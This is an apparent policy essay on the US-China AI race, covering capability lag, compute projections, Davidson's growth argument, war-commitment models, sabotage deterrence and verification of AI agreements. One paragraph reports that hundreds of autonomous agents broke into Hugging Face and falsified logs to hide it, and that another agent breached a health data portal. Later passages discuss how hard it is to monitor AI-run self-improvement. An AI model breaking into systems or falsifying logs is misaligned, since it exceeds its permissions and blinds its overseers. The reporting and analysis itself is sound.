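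Researchers also carry knowledge when they move between countries. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes them as exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. A few returnees can still bring home a valuable method, but the overall movement of staff helps the United States more.

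### What slows them down

Scarce chips limit experiments as well as the final training run. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, will shrink from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. Post-training, which includes practice on specialised tasks, is projected to grow from 5 to 55 per cent. Everyone can collect much the same text from the internet, but post-training requires specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is at a very early stage.

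The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips may add to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it lost access to chips. American developers are also hiding more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a guess, since the measures are too recent to evaluate. It also treats Epoch's estimate of the lag in hacking ability as an estimate for general ability.

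Models that developers keep from release make the true lag differ from the published one. If the leader holds a finished model for h_L months before releasing it, and the follower holds its own for h_F months, then

true lag = published lag + h_L − h_F.

If Chinese models are released seven months after comparable American ones, but American developers wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese developers wait one, the true lag is nine months. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek counted only publicly released models, so it left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In CAISI's later tests, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent on PortBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score.

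### From a ratio of chips to a lag in months

If capability depended only on computing power, one could calculate the lag from national stocks of chips. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute and both stocks grow g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present stock after L years, where g^L = k, so

L = ln k / ln g.

The United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China, on Epoch AI's customs-based shares. Take 3.3-fold growth a year as an assumption. Then

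L = ln 7.2 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.7 years.

Now assume that better algorithms also triple what each chip achieves every year, and that both countries get them at the same time. Effective compute grows 3.3 × 3 = 9.9-fold a year, and

L = ln 7.2 / ln 9.9 ≈ 0.86 years,

or about 10 months. If China learns of each improvement d years late, and a is the yearly gain from algorithms, the formula becomes

L = (ln k + d × ln a) / (ln g + ln a),

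and a delay of half a year raises the lag to 13 months.

The model's estimate of ten months is fairly close to the measured lag of seven, but this is weak evidence for the model because other reasonable inputs give quite different results. The earlier estimate of all the compute China can use, including smuggled and rented chips, lowers the ratio to about 5 and the lag to about eight and a half months. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and that ratio of about 14 implies a lag of 14 months. This comparison of single sites may overstate the lag, because Horinger may not be China's largest site and Chinese developers can train abroad.

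National stocks are a poor proxy for single training runs because nobody trains a model on a whole country's chips. Most of the American stock serves users or belongs to companies that compete with each other, while one Chinese developer can put a large part of what it has into a single model. Under the same assumptions about growth, a seven-month lag would require the leading American run to have only

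9.9^(7/12) ≈ 3.8

times as much compute as the leading Chinese one. Distillation could produce the same lag at a higher ratio. Nor do chips guarantee a place at the top. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet its Gemini 4 Argon still ranked below models from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### The same model on fewer chips

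A state that matches a leading model seven months late doesn't match what the leader could do with it. At 3.3-fold growth, China's stock in seven months' time will be

3.3^(7/12) / 7.2 ≈ 0.28

of the American stock today. If the model needs the same computing power for each answer, China can then run just over a quarter as many copies as the United States could when the model was new. By that time the United States will have a better model and twice as many chips.

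Chinese models' low prices do not clearly make up for this. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Most of this 45-fold difference probably reflects the high price of Opus. When CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test. Prices also include profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how many chips an answer takes.

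For a cyberattack, a few copies may be enough. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Real networks have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacked, so repeated attempts would be riskier for an attacker. Still, a model lag of a few months leaves defenders little more time than that to prepare. AISI describes the lag as the time defenders have to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

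The number of copies matters much more when AI does a large share of a country's office work or does research on AI itself. Suppose research speed is proportional to the number of copies raised to the power λ. With 7.2 times as many copies, the leader would work 7.2 times as fast if λ were 1, about 2.7 times as fast if it were 0.5, and 1.5 times as fast if it were 0.2. The true value is unknown but probably well below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for experiments, though the leader also has more chips for those. The extra speed lengthens the lead less if discoveries soon reach followers through papers, staff and copied answers, but companies have a stronger reason to hide discoveries they expect to be worth more.

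## Could one state's lead become permanent?

Projections to 2031 put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 70 per cent, roughly what it is now. That would preserve the American lead but not make it permanent. A permanent lead would probably require the leader's economy to grow faster and faster while it kept other countries from copying its technology. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but fear of it may lead a government to act before finding out.

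### Compute shares to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 373 in 2031. Yearly growth would slow from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of its most advanced chipmaking machines. China's share would rise from 11 to 15 per cent. The 15 per cent figure comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

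Xie and colleagues add up companies' disclosed expansion plans and get only 48.5 gigawatts for 2030. By Europe 2031's count, the world already has more than half of that, so the total is best treated as a minimum. The total is probably much too low for China, where many sites show no public evidence of AI use.

| Projection | World total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031, for 2031, by electricity | 373 GW | Just under 70% | 15% |
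| The same, converted to computing power | – | 76 to 78% | 3 to 7% |
| Xie and colleagues, for 2030, by electricity | 48.5 GW | 73% | 5% |

How can China's share rise while Huawei, its largest chipmaker, falls further behind Nvidia? Part of the answer is the unit. Europe 2031 acknowledges that gigawatts flatter China, whose chips do less work with the same electricity. China now has about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. A Chinese gigawatt therefore supplies

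(5 / 95) / (11.5 / 88.5) ≈ 0.41

times as much computing power as a gigawatt elsewhere. If that ratio holds until 2031, 15 per cent of the electricity will give China

(0.41 × 15) / (0.41 × 15 + 85) ≈ 7%

of the computing power. If foreign chips improve faster and the ratio falls to 0.2, China will have about 3 per cent. Its share of the electricity can thus rise while its share of the computing power falls.

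This only partly resolves the conflict, because China still has to get the chips. To reach 15 per cent of 373 gigawatts, China would need 56 gigawatts, up from a little over 3 today, so it would have to add around 10 a year. Huawei is expected to make 0.88 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At the roughly 1.6 kilowatts each that Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply, those chips would use 1.4 gigawatts. If Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and Huawei makes 1 per cent as much in 2028, the chips it makes that year would use only a little over 2 gigawatts.

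Other Chinese designers would add something, and Chinese memory production could grow quickly after 2028. American chips could fill the rest of the gap. But in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The 15 per cent therefore looks high, unless China's memory shortage ends soon or both governments reopen the chip trade.

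### When AI does the research

None of these projections accounts for AI that speeds up its own development. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Chinese experts discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. They agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

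Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose also that each doubling of all the research done so far produces r doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes about 21 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer, and progress slows even though the researchers never stop multiplying. Nobody has been able to measure r for a laboratory run by AI. Experiments also need chips, which the formula ignores, and that makes acceleration less likely.

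If AI progress accelerated, the same delay would leave the follower further behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If software efficiency doubles every seven months, that delay makes the leader's software twice as efficient as the follower's, but if it doubles every month, the delay is seven doublings and the leader's software is 128 times as efficient. The follower would go through the same acceleration seven months later, so the leader would have to use those months to gain a lasting advantage.

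### Davidson's argument about growth

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

Economies have lately grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects this to end once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, because a country could then turn output into more workers, who produce more output. He illustrates the result with a hyperbolic curve,

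Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a larger economy grows faster. The table starts with a leader that has 60 per cent of world output and grows at 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2% |
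| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 100% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so it must fail before then. Because most of the leader's gain comes in the last ten years, the argument depends on growth reaching extreme rates before something stops it. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to raise growth nearly that much.

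### Energy and materials

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If output doubled every year and energy use rose with it, the economy would use as much as all that sunlight after

log₂(173,000 / 20) ≈ 13 years.

More efficient machines would postpone the limit, but ordinary delays in construction and supply would slow growth before it was reached. A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in a rich country. American companies avoid some of the wait by installing gas turbines beside their data centres, and Xie and colleagues expect on-site power plants to supply 20 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. Delays in obtaining lithography machines are harder to avoid, and Europe 2031 expects them to slow the growth of compute. Once enough robots have been built, they might one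 day build power stations and chip factories much faster.

Davidson accepts that growth must eventually stop. The followers would then catch up, unless the leader had already taken resources that they could never match. He thinks those resources could be in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, which would make its lead permanent but no larger. But if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, it would dominate. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

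### Trade and copying

A country can't outgrow the others if they trade among themselves and together have more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A quarter can't literally rise eightfold, but if the American economy grew to eight times its present size relative to everyone else's, its share would be

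(8 × 25) / (8 × 25 + 75) ≈ 73%.

The United States and its allies already have more than half between them, so an alliance could outgrow its rivals without any such leap if its members stayed together.

No country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the American share of world output unchanged. This assumption is generous to the United States, which gets nearly all its new AI chips from Taiwan. The industry its lead depends on could suffer more than its rivals' industries. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader accepting slower growth for a while.

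He finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can learn from an announcement alone, as they did from OpenAI's first reasoning models, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems to, say, German factories, which have the workers and machines that AI lacks. The resulting robots would be in Germany and would build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

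A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, thinks copying would become much harder once AI systems did the research. No human would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or hire away. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

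That argument is reasonable for spies and leaks, but it doesn't cover products. To earn money from its AI, a country has to let customers use it, and those customers can learn from what it does. The evidence so far favours Davidson's caution, because Chinese developers have stayed within about 14 months of the frontier since 2023 despite secrecy and export controls.

The case for a permanent lead is even harder to make for a single company. Davidson supposes that an AI company with a temporary monopoly buys $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in that time. If it doubles once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the early period, it reaches only $1.7 trillion. He has since come to think the faster growth is more plausible.

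Lasting dominance therefore requires extreme growth, more than half of world output, and a government willing to stop its own companies from selling abroad. It also requires that no other country use force to stop the leading state, a condition Davidson deliberately leaves out.

### A promise the stronger side can't make

War is destructive, so two sides could nearly always do better by agreeing beforehand on the division they expect fighting to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that states have secrets and reasons to bluff about their strength. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a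 Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts.

Suppose two states divide a prize of 100 in each of four periods. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and fighting costs each side 10, once. The declining state would have a 50 per cent chance of winning in the first period but only 10 per cent afterwards. If it fights now, it can expect

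0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190.

If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole 100. Three periods then remain, and by fighting for them the declining state could expect only

0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20.

The rising state has no reason to give the declining state more than that, so the best credible peace is worth 100 + 20 = 120, and the declining state attacks.

War leaves both states worse off, because each gets 190 from it and would get 200 from an even split of the 400. The rising state would gladly promise the declining state its half, with 100 now and another 100 later. But the declining state knows in advance that once the first period is over, the rising state can keep 80 of the second 100 without risking a war.

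Peace would hold in this example if the declining state's chance of winning fell only to a third, because a credible peace would then be worth 100 + (1/3 × 300 − 10) = 190, as much as war. Slower shifts in power are therefore safer. Peace would also hold if a war cost the declining state more than 100, a quarter of everything at stake.

A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is a good reason to doubt that China would openly attack the United States over AI. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, though it alone had nuclear weapons and knew it would lose that advantage. But a state that expects the conflict to stay limited has less to lose from sabotage, a cyberattack or a blockade of Taiwan than from a war between nuclear powers.

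If American AI accelerated, China would lose power relative to the United States. Washington might promise to share the benefits, but no president can bind the next one, and no court could force a dominant United States to keep the promise. China's hold on rare earths would count for more. China could withhold them later if the United States broke its promise, which makes the promise more believable. An American supply chain free of Chinese materials would be less vulnerable to blackmail, but it would also give China less reason to wait rather than act early.

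In practice, the Chinese and US governments make promises that last only weeks. China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, shortly after the tariff truce ends, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Such deals need little trust, but they do nothing about a shift in power that either side expects in three years.

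### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same danger, but they think it can keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state openly seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that states that know this will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

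A state trying to sabotage a rival's bid for a permanent lead could start by spying, then covertly tamper with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies and data centres, and finally bomb them. Unlike nuclear retaliation, these steps have to come before the bid succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late.

The chance of stopping the bid in time therefore matters a great deal. Let B be what success is worth to the bidder, D what it loses if a rival wrecks the project, and q the probability that the rival does so in time. The threat deters only if

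q > B / (B + D).

If a developer values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 if its project were wrecked, the chance of wrecking has to exceed 83 per cent to deter it. The loss may be small compared with the value of dominance, because a developer can replace chips and restore a model's weights from copies.

Such a high probability requires good detection. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing, and a research programme run by AI agents would look much like a service for paying customers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong session, warned that even companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

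Supporters can reply that rivals don't need satellites to spy on a frontier developer. It has thousands of employees they could try to recruit, and they have watched it for years. That is true today, but if the LessWrong commenter is right, the employees worth recruiting would be gone by the time the bid was close to success.

Red lines are a second difficulty, because AI improves in small steps and a rival has to decide which one justifies an attack. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another possible red line is research without human involvement, but if the industry is already dealing with early forms of it, the line would have to be a matter of degree, such as how much of the research no human reviews. Nuclear powers have deterred one another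 without saying exactly what would make them fire, but their rivals could at least see an invasion begin.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Iran put Amazon's data centres in the Gulf out of service, but most American capacity is in the United States, and bombing it would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to put data centres far from cities and to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it also deters less, because a victim that can't identify the attacker may not know what the attack was meant to discourage. If the victim does identify the attacker, it may retaliate.

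Accidents could also look like attacks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have concluded that Washington had ordered it.

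A threat also works only if it comes with a promise to spare those who comply. A state that gives up its bid for dominance needs to believe that its rival won't sabotage it anyway or use the pause to overtake it. Fear of sabotage may well make governments more careful, but it doesn't solve this commitment problem.

### The talks that began in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The current dialogue began in September 2026, when the two governments first discussed AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue it and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes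 both official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. In early December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was still unclear, and Bessent and He had apparently not held a follow-up meeting at the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

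An incident channel is a modest goal, but it needs rules and staff as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. Public statements in mid-November didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An incident channel is still the easiest of these agreements to keep, because both sides benefit from a warning that prevents a mistaken retaliation.

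According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. It also recalls that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

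The new understanding covers much more than the nuclear one and is correspondingly vaguer. It isn't clear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In the earlier example of a cell of 20 people checking 1,000 targets a day, a human would be involved in every decision, for about 14 minutes each.

Neither government has proposed limiting AI development itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and he and Sam Altman of OpenAI say their companies have slowed down in recent months. Gao answered in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Both governments have equally good strategic reasons to refuse limits. A freeze would hold China at about a seventh of American compute, and a common ceiling would eliminate the American advantage. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council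 official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### What inspectors would have to see

| Limit | What the other side must check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Whether companies report them and officials pass them on | Silence may mean that nothing happened |
| Human control of military operations | Who approved a strike, and on what information | The records are secret |
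| A cap on training runs | Where the chips are and what they compute | Undeclared chips |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | How much research AI does without supervision | It looks like ordinary inference |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor this understanding. A cap on training runs would be easier to verify, because training uses many chips for a long time.

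Yonadav Shavit worked out a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and inspectors would compare the snapshots from a random sample of chips with the developer's account of its training. Suppose 1 per cent of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden run. In China that would be around 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for serious training. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would find at least one of these with probability

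1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The calculation assumes that the country has declared all its chips. Owners of smuggled chips in China would be unlikely to register them without an amnesty from Washington. American developers would object to letting foreign inspectors near their model weights. A shared laboratory, or equipment that reported only whether a run had exceeded the limit, might protect the secrets, but both governments would have to trust the equipment.

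A limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves would be much harder to check. Inspectors would have to distinguish agents doing AI research from agents writing software for a bank, perhaps on the same chips, and to do that they would have to read a company's most valuable work.

Inspections would also have to be frequent. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 73 days to train, so a developer could start and finish a similar run between two quarterly visits. Inspectors would still find the violation in the snapshots at the next visit, but by then the developer would have the weights and could have hidden copies.
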